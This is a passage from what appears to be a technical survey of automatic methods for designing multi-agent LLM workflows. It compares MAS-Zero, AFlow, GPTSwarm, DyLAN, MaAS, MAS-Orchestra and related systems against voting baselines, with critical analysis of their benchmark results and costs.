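MAS-Zero ranks the answers by frequency, which favors common answers, and then removes the clearly invalid ones. In this example it removes 133.2, because a count has to be a whole number. Finally, the meta-agent reads the reasoning behind the remaining candidates and picks one. A majority vote would return 101, and so would the last design. MAS-Zero therefore gets this question right only if the meta-agent identifies the minority answer as correct from its reasoning.

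Ke and colleagues argue that choosing from a short list is easier than judging each answer on its own. That seems reasonable, but *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that the verifier favours candidates early in the list.

### What it costs

MAS-Zero's pseudocode has no early exit, so even easy questions go through all four building blocks and all five designs. The verifier can still choose the answer from the single chain of thought, but the user has to pay for all the other model calls too.

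MAS-Zero makes roughly 80 model calls for one question if it tries five designs the size of the one above. That design makes 12 calls: one for each of the first two sub-tasks, five for self-consistency, and five for the debate (two agents over two rounds, plus a final decision). Five designs of that size make 60 calls. The building blocks in MAS-Init add at least 13 with the same settings, and the meta-agent needs about seven for designing, revising and choosing.

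Ke and colleagues nevertheless report that MAS-Zero cost less than AFlow on all three of their benchmarks when the cost of AFlow's search is included. This result depends heavily on the number of test questions. AFlow's search is a one-time cost, and on the math benchmark it was spread over only 24 problems. MAS-Zero repeats its design work for every question, so AFlow becomes relatively cheaper as the number of questions grows.

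### Results by model

The main tests used AIME24, the 2024 edition of an American math competition with whole-number answers from 0 to 999, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option science questions at graduate level. Ke and colleagues set aside a fifth of each benchmark for the methods that need a validation set, which left 24 math problems and 166 science questions for the test. Self-consistency took nine samples per question, to match MAS-Zero's nine candidates. The table gives the plain average of the two benchmark scores, with the named model in every role:

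| Model | Self-consistency | Debate | AFlow | MAS-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.02 | 25.58 | 33.91 | 41.97 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.19 | 35.72 | 40.46 | 44.95 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33.03 | 28.87 | 41.06 | 40.49 |

With GPT-4o, MAS-Zero's average score is 8 points higher than AFlow's. (The paper's text gives 13.03, which doesn't match its own table.) More than three quarters of the 8-point lead comes from three problems on AIME24, where MAS-Zero scored 33.33% and AFlow 20.83%. That test has only 24 problems, so each one is worth about four points on AIME24 and two points in the average. MAS-Zero's AIME24 score also had a standard deviation of 5.89 points over three runs, or about one and a half problems. The 166 science questions give a steadier comparison, and MAS-Zero led on those by six questions, 50.60% to 46.99%.

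AFlow was also at a disadvantage on AIME24 because its validation set was a fifth of the 30 problems. Six problems are too few to reliably distinguish a good workflow from a lucky one. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how AFlow would do with a validation set of normal size, though it can be read as a point in MAS-Zero's favor, since MAS-Zero was built for cases where labels are scarce. Despite the small validation set, AFlow scored slightly higher than MAS-Zero with Qwen2.5-32B.

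The advantage almost disappears with o3-mini, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before it answers. MAS-Zero averaged 83.38, and plain debate, one of its own building blocks, averaged 82.22. These averages match 27 of 30 math problems and 152 of 198 science questions for MAS-Zero, and 26 and 154 for debate, so the test seems to have used the full benchmarks. If those counts are right, debate answered one more question correctly in total. All of these models are old, and if stronger models gain less from MAS-Zero, the GPT-4o result is a poor guide to how much current models would gain. Even the GPT-4o lead may not be reliable, since MAS-Zero finished 11 points behind a five-sample vote on GPQA when Jwalapuram and colleagues repeated the comparison.

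MAS-Zero's largest relative gain was in coding. On a set of real bug reports from open-source software, MAS-Zero with GPT-4o fixed 25.83% of the bugs, compared with 16.25% for AFlow and 9.17% for a single chain of thought. According to the paper, MAS-Verify does not apply here because running the code shows whether a fix is correct. The paper doesn't explain how MAS-Zero's final answer was chosen instead. If the tests were used to choose it, a bug counted as fixed whenever any candidate passed, while the other methods had only one attempt.

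### Where the gain comes from

To find out which stages matter, Ke and colleagues removed them one at a time, with GPT-4o as the model:

| Version | Average of AIME24 and GPQA | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full MAS-Zero | 41.97 | |
| Without MAS-Init | 30.46 | −11.51 |
| Without MAS-Evolve | 34.37 | −7.60 |
| Without MAS-Verify | 20.27 | −21.70 |

(The scores in the last two rows also appear to come from the full benchmarks, so those drops are approximate.)

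MAS-Evolve, the stage that designs the systems, affects the score least. Without it, MAS-Zero runs four standard methods and a model picks one of their answers, which scores 34.37, about the same as AFlow. Without MAS-Init, only the five custom designs supply answers, and the score falls to 30.46, about the same as self-consistency.

The version without MAS-Verify takes the answer of the last design and scores 20.27. A single chain of thought from GPT-4o averages 27.06 on the same two benchmarks, so the workflow does worse after five rounds of feedback and revision than asking the model once. Ke and colleagues also report that accuracy rises with the number of rounds. These results can both be true if each round helps mainly by adding another candidate to the list, whether or not the designs improve.

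The project page for Salesforce AI Research's *MAS-Zero* similarly calls MAS-Verify "the critical stage" and says that the ability of the agents solving the sub-tasks limits the gains, however good the meta-agent is.

These ablations can't fully separate the effect of good designs from the effect of extra attempts. Removing MAS-Init leaves five candidates instead of nine, and removing MAS-Evolve leaves four, so some of each drop may come from having fewer answers to choose from. A better control would use the same verifier to choose among nine ordinary chains of thought. If that worked as well, the designs would be adding nothing. The self-consistency baseline is close to this control because it also uses nine samples, but it selects the answer by vote, while MAS-Zero selects it based on the reasoning.

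The details of the design process seem to matter. When Ke and colleagues kept the feedback step but dropped the checks for solvability and completeness, accuracy on GPQA fell from 50.60% to 42.17%, a loss of 14 questions. This suggests that a critic is more useful when it is given specific things to look for than when it is only asked to criticize. When they told the meta-agent not to split questions into sub-tasks, accuracy on AIME24 fell from 33.33% to 20.83%, but this is weaker evidence because the difference is only three problems.

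### The perfect verifier

To see how much a better verifier could add, Ke and colleagues replaced MAS-Verify with an oracle, a program that is given the right answer and accepts any candidate that matches it. Accuracy on GPQA rose from about 51% to nearly 95%. They take this as a sign of how much MAS-Zero could gain as verifiers improve.

The figure is much less impressive than it looks, because GPQA questions have four options. A random guess is wrong with probability 0.75, so nine independent guesses are all wrong with probability 0.75⁹, or about 7.5%. An oracle that picks the correct answer whenever it appears among nine random guesses would therefore score about 92%.

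A slightly more realistic calculation lands almost exactly on the reported number. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, and choose k so that a single attempt scores 50.6%, like MAS-Zero:

```
one attempt:           k + (1 − k) × 0.25   = 0.506,  so k = 0.34
nine with an oracle:   0.34 + 0.66 × 0.925  = 0.95
```

No realistic verifier could raise this model's score from 51% to 95%, because its correct guesses have no better reasoning behind them than its wrong ones. GPT-4o surely doesn't behave exactly like this, but a high oracle score could come either from nine thoughtful designs or from knowing a third of the answers and guessing the rest. Worse designs can even get higher oracle scores, since a workflow that varies its guesses across the options is more likely to hit the right answer at least once than one that repeats the same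 mistake. AIME24 would be a better test, because nine random guesses among 1,000 possible answers would include the right one less than 1% of the time.

In the same experiment, Ke and colleagues credited AFlow, ADAS and another automatic method with no improvement from the oracle, arguing that these methods cannot use an external verifier. But a user can run a fixed workflow several times and check each answer. In an experiment of this kind, reported in *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?* (2026), researchers ran AFlow's best workflow five times on each question and counted the question as covered if any run got it right. The number of questions covered was about the same as the number answered correctly by ScoreFlow, which generates a workflow for each question. Five different AFlow workflows, run once each, covered more.

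The researchers conclude that much of the apparent benefit of per-question design could come from repeated attempts at the same question. Their comparison also has the oracle problem, which here favors the fixed workflows. Coverage assumes that someone can always identify the right answer among five, while ScoreFlow's accuracy is measured without that help. A fair test would give both methods the same number of attempts and the same imperfect verifier.

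## What other ways are there to search over agents and their connections?

AFlow and MAS-Zero both have a language model rewrite a workflow after reading about its mistakes. Many other methods instead use ordinary machine learning to decide which agents take part and whose output each one reads. A third group trains a language model in advance to write a good workflow on the first attempt.

### Learning which connections to keep

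GPTSwarm (2024) starts from a fixed set of agents and gives each possible connection between them a probability. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the training. All probabilities start at 0.5. In each iteration, GPTSwarm draws a graph by tossing a weighted coin for every connection, runs that graph on a batch of training questions, and scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A standard rule called REINFORCE then makes the choices that went with high scores more likely. For one connection, the rule is roughly:

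```
p = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ))
θ ← θ + learning rate × average of [score × (x − p)]
```

Here p is the connection's probability, θ is the number that training adjusts, and x is 1 if the drawn graph contained the connection and 0 if it didn't. Suppose two graphs that contain the connection get scores of 0.8 and 0.7, and two that don't get scores of 0.6 and 0.5. The average is then (0.40 + 0.35 − 0.30 − 0.25) / 4 = 0.05. With a learning rate of 0.4, θ rises from 0 to 0.02 and p from 50% to 50.5%.

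The steps have to be small because each score rates the whole graph, not its individual connections. Five agents have 20 possible connections, and so about a million possible graphs, and a useless connection gets credit whenever it appears in a good one. Only many runs can average this out. The starting values may matter too, and researchers who use GPTSwarm as a baseline choose different ones. *Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2026) starts every connection at 0.10, while *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* uses 0.9 for the connections in a given template and 0.1 for the rest.

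GPTSwarm can also tune the agents' prompts, but it ends with one set of connections for all questions. *Adaptive Orchestration of Modular Generative Information Access Systems* (2025) criticizes this as unable to adapt to different users and queries. Connections also may not be the right thing to tune. *Multi-Agent Design* (2025) compared GPTSwarm with its own method, MASS, which searches over prompts and topology together. Tuning the graph mainly made a fully connected team more efficient to run and did less for accuracy. MASS gained 8% on MATH and 6% on HumanEval over graph optimization, and better prompts contributed more to those gains than better connections did. Its default prompt optimizer rewrites the instructions and picks worked examples at the same time.

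### Letting agents rate one another

DyLAN selects agents without needing the right answers. In *A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) first run a trial in which all candidates discuss a task over several rounds. From the second round on, each agent also rates the answers from the previous round. DyLAN then works backward from the last round to calculate each agent's contribution. An agent's contribution to a round is the sum of the ratings it received, each multiplied by the rater's contribution to the following round.

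Take three agents who always give these (made-up) ratings:

| Rater | Rating for A | Rating for B | Rating for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

If all three agents count equally in the last round, their contributions in the round before are 0.50 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.17 for C. One round earlier, A's contribution is 0.50 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.4 + 0.17 × 0.6 = 0.48, because A's rating of itself (0.5) now counts for more than C's rating of A (0.6). DyLAN adds up each agent's contributions over all rounds and keeps the highest scorers, so it would remove C first.

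The smaller team then answers the question. A model acting as a ranker drops the weakest agents along the way, and the discussion stops once more than two thirds of the agents agree. Liu and colleagues took the two-thirds rule from distributed computing, where a group of 3p + 1 computers can tolerate p faulty ones. The theory guarantees that the working computers agree, but not that their answer is right, and agents that share a misconception will also rate a wrong answer highly.

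With GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, cutting the team from 12 agents to 8 raised the score from 76.2% to 82.9% and reduced the average number of calls from 23 to 17. The paper highlights a 25-point gain in college mathematics, from 40% to 65%. The researchers used a fifth of the test questions in each subject, or about 20 in college mathematics, so the gain amounts to five questions. Across all subjects, selecting agents added one point. On competition math, giving the agents different specialties, such as algebra and geometry, made no significant difference, so the researchers gave them all the same prompt for that test.

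### Drawing a new graph for each question

*G-Designer* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to choose the connections between agents after it receives the question. A small text-embedding model turns the question and each agent's role into lists of 384 numbers. The agents start in a simple chain, with the question as an extra node linked to all of them, and a graph network updates each node's numbers using those of its neighbors. From the updated numbers, the system computes a probability for each connection, then removes weak connections while keeping the graph fairly close to the original chain.

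The training signal is the same as GPTSwarm's, but it adjusts the weights of the network, so training on one question can change the graph for another. Training needs only 40 or 80 questions. On grade-school math, it used 0.27 million tokens, compared with 5.5 million for GPTSwarm. The finished systems used almost the same number of tokens on the test questions (8.2 and 8.4 million).

With five GPT-4 agents, G-Designer averaged 89.8% on six benchmarks, while GPTSwarm averaged 87.3% and a fully connected team 86.6%. The comparison with single-agent methods is less convincing. The researchers weakened self-consistency by running it at temperature 0, as in the AFlow paper. Another single-agent method, which asks the model again with its earlier answers as hints, averaged 88.2% and did slightly better than G-Designer on grade-school math.

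ARG-Designer (2026) builds its graph one agent at a time. At each step, it either stops or picks a role for a new agent and chooses which earlier agents will send it messages. Messages only run from earlier agents to later ones, so the graph can't contain a loop. ARG-Designer learned by imitating graphs that had solved their training questions, so its training didn't specifically favor small graphs. *Reward-Guided Autoregressive Graph Generation for Efficient Multi-Agent Communication Topology Design* (Suwannapichat, Changaival and colleagues, 2026) added a reward that does. It gives 0.6 for a right answer, up to 0.3 for using few agents and up to 0.1 for using few connections.

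A large graph that succeeds receives a reward of at least 0.6, and a small one that fails receives at most 0.4, so the researchers conclude that the system never sacrifices correctness for compactness. That holds only when the outcome is known, and the designer has to choose a graph before the run. A large graph that is right 90% of the time scores 0.54 on average, while a tiny one that is right 40% of the time scores about 0.24 + 0.4 = 0.64, so a designer that maximized this reward directly would choose the tiny one. The designer instead learns from the rankings of a second network, which is trained to rank pairs of graphs, with less weight on pairs in which both succeeded. Suwannapichat and colleagues report that token use fell by 20.5% on average while accuracy stayed at ARG-Designer's level.

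*FlowMAS* is an attempt to keep the designs varied. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowMAS*, use a generative flow network, a technique from drug discovery that learns to produce each candidate with a probability proportional to its reward. If three workflows have rewards of 6, 3 and 1, the network should produce them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, whereas a search for the maximum would settle on the first. The network adds one node or connection after another, and it receives extra rewards along the way for unfamiliar structures, for messages that together say more about the right answer than they do separately, and for messages that differ from each other. For K messages arriving at one agent, the last of these is

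```
reward = (2^H − 1) / (K − 1)
```

where H measures how evenly the messages spread over different directions in the embedding space. For two messages, the reward is 1 if they have nothing in common, 0 if they are identical, and 0.38 if their similarity is 0.8. This discourages paying for the same message twice. But two agents who independently reach the same right answer will also tend to write similar messages, and that agreement is exactly what makes a vote informative.

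FlowMAS scored an average of 6.1 points higher than other automatic methods across three backbone models. That average includes all the competitors, even weak ones, so FlowMAS's lead over the best of them must be smaller.

### How many different graphs are worth having?

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Codebook Agent*, dispute an assumption all these designers make, that the right graph is hard to find. They trained a network to compress successful graphs into a numbered list, the codebook, and the network used at most six entries, even when the list had room for 64. They conclude that useful designs reduce to about six graphs.

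The training data alone could explain this result. For each benchmark, the researchers ran 50 tasks on six fixed graphs: a chain, a star, a fully connected graph and three random ones. Six entries are enough for a network trained on only six different graphs. A separate test gives better evidence that a designer may only need to choose from a handful of simple graphs. In seven settings, the best of the chain, the star and the fully connected graph came within 1.4 points of every generated graph. The choice among the three still matters, because the best one varied by setting and the gaps between them reached 4.3 points.

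The same paper found that teams with more connections tended to use fewer tokens, although many designers estimate token use by counting connections and assume that more messages mean more tokens. In Yu and colleagues' records, the correlation between connections and tokens was about −0.4, because agents that received less from others wrote longer answers. On competition math, a chain used 2.9 times as many tokens as a fully connected team. The reward-guided designer still saved tokens, perhaps because it mostly penalizes the number of agents, and dropping an agent saves a whole call.

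Some designers also can't distinguish between candidate graphs when all the agents have the same role, as they do on many benchmarks. These designers rank graphs with a graph network. If every node starts with the same numbers and updates them by averaging over its neighbors, the average is the same however the nodes are connected, so all graphs get the same score. The paper says this also holds for networks that add up the neighbors' numbers, but that seems wrong, since a node with three neighbors would get a larger sum than a node with one. Teams with distinct roles, such as G-Designer's, don't have this problem.

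Codebook Agent picks up to five graphs from its list for each question and ranks them with a small network trained on measured token use. It averaged 84.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 83.0% for the best earlier design method, and used 22% to 33% fewer tokens than a standard generate-and-rank pipeline. Each result comes from a single run.

### Sampling from a network of operators

*Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MaAS, which works with larger pieces, such as chain of thought, debate or ReAct. It builds a network with four layers, each of which offers the same set of these operators. A small neural network, the controller, chooses a path through the layers for each question. In each layer it scores the operators and selects them from the highest score down until their total exceeds 0.3. For example, it selects both of the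 top two if they score 0.25 and 0.20, but only the first if that one scores 0.40. One of the options is an early exit, which ends the workflow at that layer.

During training, MaAS samples four workflows per question and weights each one as follows:

```
weight = (its share of the total score) − λ × (its share of the total cost)
```

The largest λ in the experiments is 0.01, so the cost term subtracts at most 0.01. If two of the four workflows are right, each of those two gets a weight of almost 0.5 and the other two get slightly less than zero, whatever they cost. When all four are right, they tie on score and only the cost separates them. Such ties are apparently common enough to matter, since removing the cost term raised the price per question by 37% on HumanEval and 49% on MATH, with almost no change in accuracy.

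MaAS also has a language model revise the operators themselves, including their prompts, temperatures and internal steps. This revision contributed most to accuracy. Removing it lowered the score by 2.7 points on HumanEval and 3.6 on MATH, while removing the early exit lowered it by 1.4 and 0.3 points. As with MASS, the wording of the operators' prompts seems to matter at least as much as how the operators are connected.

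With GPT-4o-mini, MaAS averaged 83.6% on five math and coding benchmarks, and AFlow averaged 82.3%. On MATH, MaAS led by half a point, or about three questions at most, but it was much cheaper. Training on MATH cost $3.38 with MaAS and $22.50 with AFlow, and running the test questions cost $0.42 and $1.66. The strongest evidence for tailoring workflows to each question comes from GAIA, a benchmark that mixes web browsing, file reading and other assistant tasks, where MaAS scored 20.7%, GPTSwarm 16.3% and AFlow 8.0%.

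### Training a model to write the workflow

A language model can also learn to write the whole workflow in one go. *MAS-GPT* (2025) trains a model on pairs of questions and suitable workflows, after which a single call turns a new question into an executable program. *ScoreFlow* (2025) uses preference optimization, which trains the generator to favor higher-scoring workflows. *FlowReasoner* (2025) first teaches a model to imitate DeepSeek R1's reasoning about workflow design, then improves it by reinforcement learning, running its workflows and rewarding performance, low complexity and efficiency. FlowReasoner beat OpenAI's o1-mini by 10.5% on three coding benchmarks.

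In *MAS-Orchestra*, Ke, Ming and colleagues (2026) object that a model that designs in code often has to reproduce the full code of every agent, which becomes impractical for complex ones such as a search agent. Their designer, the orchestrator, has only two commands, `create_agent` and `create_flow`. It knows each available agent's name and settings but not its inner workings. It writes the complete workflow before anything runs, and an ordinary program then carries it out.

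The orchestrator learns by comparing several workflows for the same question. Each workflow gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and training measures how far each reward is above or below the group's average. If two of eight workflows succeed, the average is 0.25. The usual version of the method also divides each difference by the group's standard deviation, so each success counts as +1.7 and each failure as −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the orchestrator learns nothing from the question, so training needs questions that it can solve sometimes but not always.

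The orchestrator is the small model Qwen2.5-7B, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B does the work:

| Method | AIME24 | AIME25 | GPQA | HotpotQA | BrowseComp+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, chain of thought | 50.0 | 45.0 | 60.5 | 33.6 | 1.1 |
| Best single ready-made agent | 62.1 | 57.5 | 64.1 | 46.4 | 8.6 |
| AFlow | 62.5 | 53.3 | 65.4 | – | – |
| MAS-Orchestra | 66.3 | 61.3 | 65.2 | 49.0 | 11.0 |

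MAS-Orchestra scores slightly below AFlow on GPQA, although Ke and colleagues write that it beats strong baselines on every benchmark. On the first three benchmarks, they limited the orchestrator to one agent per question. It could choose among chain of thought, self-consistency, debate and self-refinement, so designing a workflow for these questions meant picking a ready-made method. Debate was the best single agent in the table on all three, and MAS-Orchestra's lead over it on AIME24 is just over one problem out of 30. On the last two benchmarks, which require facts from several documents, the orchestrator could use any number of agents, but MAS-Orchestra finished only 2 to 3 points ahead of a single search agent.

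AFlow and the other search methods in this comparison had to use the same 7B model to design workflows. MAS-Zero could not produce any valid workflows with it. The comparison therefore shows what training adds to a small model, but not how a trained small model compares with an untrained strong one.

### Programs that send messages and call tools

Two systems from 2026 return to searching for programs, but for tasks that agents can't solve by voting. *QueenBee* (Tian, Yao and Cui, 2026) is designed for teams in which each agent sees only part of the information. It searches for a Python program that decides, in each round, whether each agent sends a message, to whom, and with what instructions. A second function decides when to stop. The agents' models stay the same throughout.

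QueenBee records why each program failed, what each change was meant to achieve, and whether the change worked. Unlike AFlow, it runs the parent program again on the same tasks as the new one, and marks a change as confirmed or refuted only if the difference between their results is large enough. It marks the rest as inconclusive.

The test consisted of 12 kinds of task that the search had not used. Scores are percentages, with partial credit:

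| Method | 5 agents, GPT-OSS-120B | 5 agents, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10 agents, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone broadcasts to everyone | 40.8 | 72.9 | 70.8 |
| Random search | 25.0 | 78.3 | 71.7 |
| GPTSwarm | 28.3 | 75.6 | 60.8 |
| G-Designer | 21.7 | 78.3 | 75.8 |
| MaAS | 13.3 | 61.1 | 82.5 |
| QueenBee | 54.4 | 83.3 | 83.7 |

QueenBee leads in every column, but the order of the others varies between columns. MaAS comes last in the first two and close to first in the third. With five DeepSeek agents, random search does as well as G-Designer. Rankings on one benchmark and one model are evidently a poor guide to which search method is best.

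*FLOWSCOUT* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds workflows around real tools. The researchers object that in methods such as AFlow, a model call can stand in for a tool, as it did in ADAS's retrieval agent. FlowScout starts from logs of successful tool use. A process-mining program, like those companies use to reconstruct their procedures from records, finds the usual sequence of calls, including branches and repetitions. FlowScout adds model calls to interpret the request and write the reply, then improves the workflow by tree search, running each candidate with the actual tools.

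One of its two scores comes from comparing the workflow's tool calls with the log:

```
tool score = calls that match in the same order / the longer of the two lists
```

If the log has three calls and the workflow makes four, two of which match, the score is 0.5. A match requires the same tool and identical arguments, so a workflow that reaches the right result through different calls loses points. The other score is a language model's rating of the final result.

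On tasks in finance, sports, travel and weather, FlowScout's tool score was at least 93% higher than the three baselines' scores, and its result score was at least 18% higher. The tool score overstates its advantage, because FlowScout optimizes that score directly. Its results varied 62% less between repeated runs than ReAct's and 28% less than AFlow's, but it cost at least 24% more to run than the baselines.

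### Workflows written at run time

Some systems skip the search and let a general model organize the work as it goes. Commercial coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can hand part of a job to a sub-agent in the middle of a task. Ke and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation for the principle that a sub-agent should have its own goal, context and tools. The main model uses each sub-agent's result to choose the next step, much as ReAct uses a search result, so the full workflow exists only once the job is done.

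*E³-Orch* (2026) is a trained version of this approach. MAS-Orchestra plans the whole task before running any of it, while E³-Orch plans up to a milestone, runs that part, and uses the results to plan the next. It can correct a bad start, and individual decisions can be scored during training as well as the final answer.

Strong general models don't always design good complete workflows in advance. Ke and colleagues used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the orchestrator without further training. On AIME24 they scored 55.0% and 45.6%, compared with 50.0% for a single agent using chain of thought. On GPQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 21.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This suggests many of its workflows failed to return a usable answer, perhaps because the command format was unfamiliar. The scores are weak evidence about current coding agents, because both models date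 from 2025 and neither could see intermediate results in this test, as a coding agent can.

### The methods side by side

| Family | What is searched | Signal | Labels needed? | Static or per-question | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned connections (GPTSwarm) | Connections, sometimes prompts | Right or wrong answers | Yes | Static | Yes, as a small graph |
| Prompts and topology together (MASS) | Prompts and connections | Task scores | Yes | Static | Yes |
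| Peer ratings (DyLAN) | Which agents take part | Agents' ratings of each other | No | Team chosen per task, discussion varies by question | Yes, but ratings may not reflect accuracy |
| Graph designers (G-Designer, ARG-Designer, FlowMAS, Codebook Agent) | Connections, sometimes roles or operators | Right answers, often with size or token cost | Yes, for training | Per-question | The graph, but not the network that chose it |
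| Operator network (MaAS) | Operators in each layer and their prompts | Right answers minus cost | Yes, for training | Per-question | The chosen operators, but not the controller |
| Trained writers (MAS-GPT, ScoreFlow, FlowReasoner, MAS-Orchestra) | The whole workflow | Example workflows or scores from running them | Yes, for training | Per-question | The code or commands, but not why the model chose them |
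| Searched programs (QueenBee, FlowScout) | Message rules or tool calls | Task scores, records of earlier runs | Yes | Static, with choices at run time | Yes, as code or a graph |
| Run-time organization (coding agents, E³-Orch) | The next step or milestone | Results so far | Only if the organizer is trained for it | Per-question | Only as a trace, once the steps have run |

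## Do generated workflows beat asking one model several times and voting?

Most published results for these methods come from their inventors, who also chose the baselines. In 2026 several groups reran the comparisons with stronger baselines. In most of their tests, a generated workflow did no better than a vote over several answers from the same model, and it often cost more. The main exceptions were hard math problems.

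### What a fair comparison holds equal

A workflow that makes ten calls has ten chances to find the right answer, so it can beat a single call even if its structure is useless. A fair comparison gives the voting baseline the same model, tools and budget as the workflow. Early papers often failed to match at least one of these. In AFlow's original tests, for example, the workflow could run programs but the voting baseline couldn't, and the baseline's samples were nearly identical because they were drawn at temperature 0. *PACE* (2026), which pools hundreds of published comparisons, recommends giving any verifier to both the workflow and the baseline.

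Counting only calls, or only the text that the model writes, can make two methods' compute budgets look equal when they aren't. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compares three debaters over three rounds with nine independent samples. Both methods use nine calls and produce about the same amount of text, but debate processes 3.4 times as many tokens in total and takes 1.6 times as long because the debaters reread each other's answers in every round.

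The search also costs money. On HumanEval, Wang and colleagues measured 84.5 million tokens for ADAS's search and another 97.5 million to answer the test questions, compared with about 0.4 and 0.9 million for their own system, FlowMAS. *Optimize Once, Execute Fast* (2026) argues that the search is a small expense for a workflow that runs many times. Its method takes 41 minutes on eight GPUs to test 2,048 random workflows, train on the results and produce a design.

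A search can also have an unfair advantage if it uses the test questions to choose the best workflow. The ADAS team confirmed to Jwalapuram and colleagues that, for the ARC puzzles, they had run every candidate on the test set and reported the best score. Suppose 30 workflows are equally good, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest score will then be about 6 points too high on average, while the score of a baseline that runs once will not be inflated in this way.

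### Six automatic methods against a vote of five

Jwalapuram and colleagues compared DyLAN, MAS-Zero, ADAS, AFlow, MaAS and MAS-Orchestra with a vote over five chains of thought. One of the colleagues, Zixuan Ke, is first author on both MAS-Zero and MAS-Orchestra, so the group had no obvious reason to make these methods look bad. They used four models that newer ones have since overtaken: GPT-4o, from 2024, and GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025.

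Besides the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the tests used HLE-Maths (the math part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions), SWE-Bench Lite (real software bugs) and BrowseComp-Plus (research questions over a fixed collection of 100,000 documents). These are the results with GPT-5, with the total cost in brackets, including any search:

| Method | GPQA-Diamond | HLE-Maths | SWE-Bench Lite | BrowseComp-Plus |
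|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 87.1% ($7) | 29.9% ($34) | 43.9% ($15) | 83.3% ($13) |
| Vote of five | 87.4% ($46) | 33.9% ($116) | 57.1% ($286) | 83.9% ($67) |
| DyLAN | 82.3% ($38) | 35.5% ($115) | 56.0% ($227) | 76.2% ($46) |
| MAS-Zero | 86.8% ($637) | 38.2% ($1,288) | 45.5% ($998) | 71.6% ($1,370) |
| ADAS | 85.2% ($832) | 34.6% ($847) | 27.2% ($125) | 67.6% ($650) |
| AFlow | 84.1% ($275) | 32.7% ($785) | 39.1% ($998) | 75.8% ($190) |
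| MaAS | 87.0% ($39) | 35.3% ($221) | 32.7% ($95) | 81.6% ($126) |
| MAS-Orchestra | 85.5% ($42) | 37.6% ($147) | 41.8% ($84) | 77.9% ($87) |

Voting has the highest score on every benchmark except HLE-Maths, where five of the six automatic methods beat it. MAS-Zero solved about seven more of the 168 problems than voting did, at 11 times the cost. MAS-Orchestra solved about six more and cost only 27% more than voting. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, DyLAN scored six points higher than voting. GPT-4o solved fewer than 5% of these problems with any method, and the researchers conclude that workflows help only when the underlying model is already strong. Part of the gain may come from tools, at least for MaAS, which could run Python on this benchmark.

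The paper's claim that voting "consistently outperforms" the automatic methods is a little too strong. On GPQA-Diamond, DyLAN beat the vote by about four points with both GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and cost less, but with GPT-5 it lost by five. The table also slightly favors the baselines, because the researchers report the best score they observed for them, so MaAS's deficit of 0.4 points on GPQA-Diamond is meaningless.

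The paper describes the automatic methods as up to ten times more expensive than the vote, but in its own figures their cost ranges from less than the vote's to 34 times as much, the highest being AFlow with GPT-4o on HLE-Maths. For AFlow and ADAS, much of the expense is a search whose cost is spread over only 166 to 268 test questions, so reusing the resulting workflows on many more questions would lower the cost per question but couldn't raise accuracy.

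Voting isn't always good value either. On GPQA-Diamond and BrowseComp-Plus, it scored less than one point above a single chain of thought but cost five to six times as much. Its 13-point gain on SWE-Bench Lite is hard to interpret, because two working patches rarely match character for character, so a program can't choose a winner by counting identical answers. The vote there also cost 19 times as much as one chain of thought, although five samples should cost about five times as much.

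The automatic methods had some handicaps. They had 32 validation questions per benchmark, so the score of a workflow that is right half the time would have a standard error of about 9 points. None of AFlow's three operators runs code. To save money, the researchers cut ADAS's search from 30 iterations to five on SWE-Bench Lite with GPT-5. Many of the finished designs also did little more than vote, so they were unlikely to beat voting by much.

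A better model helped much more than a better workflow. One GPT-5 call per question scored 87% on GPQA-Diamond for $7 in total, while AFlow with GPT-4o scored 52% for $131.

### A task built for several agents

These benchmarks may not suit teams of agents. To test this, Jwalapuram and colleagues wrote a program that generates finance problems with parts that agents can solve in parallel. Each problem contains 30 days of stock prices and the trades of two to six investors, who have all sold one stock that they have not yet bought. The question is who could have bought it first (or last) and still reached a target profit.

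In the published example, George's other trades cost about $52,627 and earned $957. He also sold 64 Nvidia shares at $184.84, and the target is a 1% profit overall. If P is the price he pays for the Nvidia shares, he needs:

```
64 × (184.84 − P) + 957  ≥  0.01 × (52,627 + 64 × P)
so P ≤ 189.67
```

George could have bought at that price on December 29. Michael needed a price of $181.82 or less, which first occurred on January 20, and the price Kevin needed never occurred, so the answer is George. Each step is easy, but a model has to pick the right numbers out of the tables and repeat the calculation for every investor.

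The researchers also built a workflow for the task by hand. One agent reads the question and lists the investors, the target and the rule for choosing a winner. A Python program then starts a separate chain of calls for each investor. An extractor finds the trades and prices, a calculator works out the required price, and the extractor looks up the dates on which the stock reached it. Ordinary code compares the dates and picks the winner. On the 588 test problems, the results were:

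| Method | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5 | Cost with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 18.9% | 48.5% | $147 |
| Vote of five | 26.1% | 57.0% | $478 |
| DyLAN | 32.7% | 61.3% | $1,190 |
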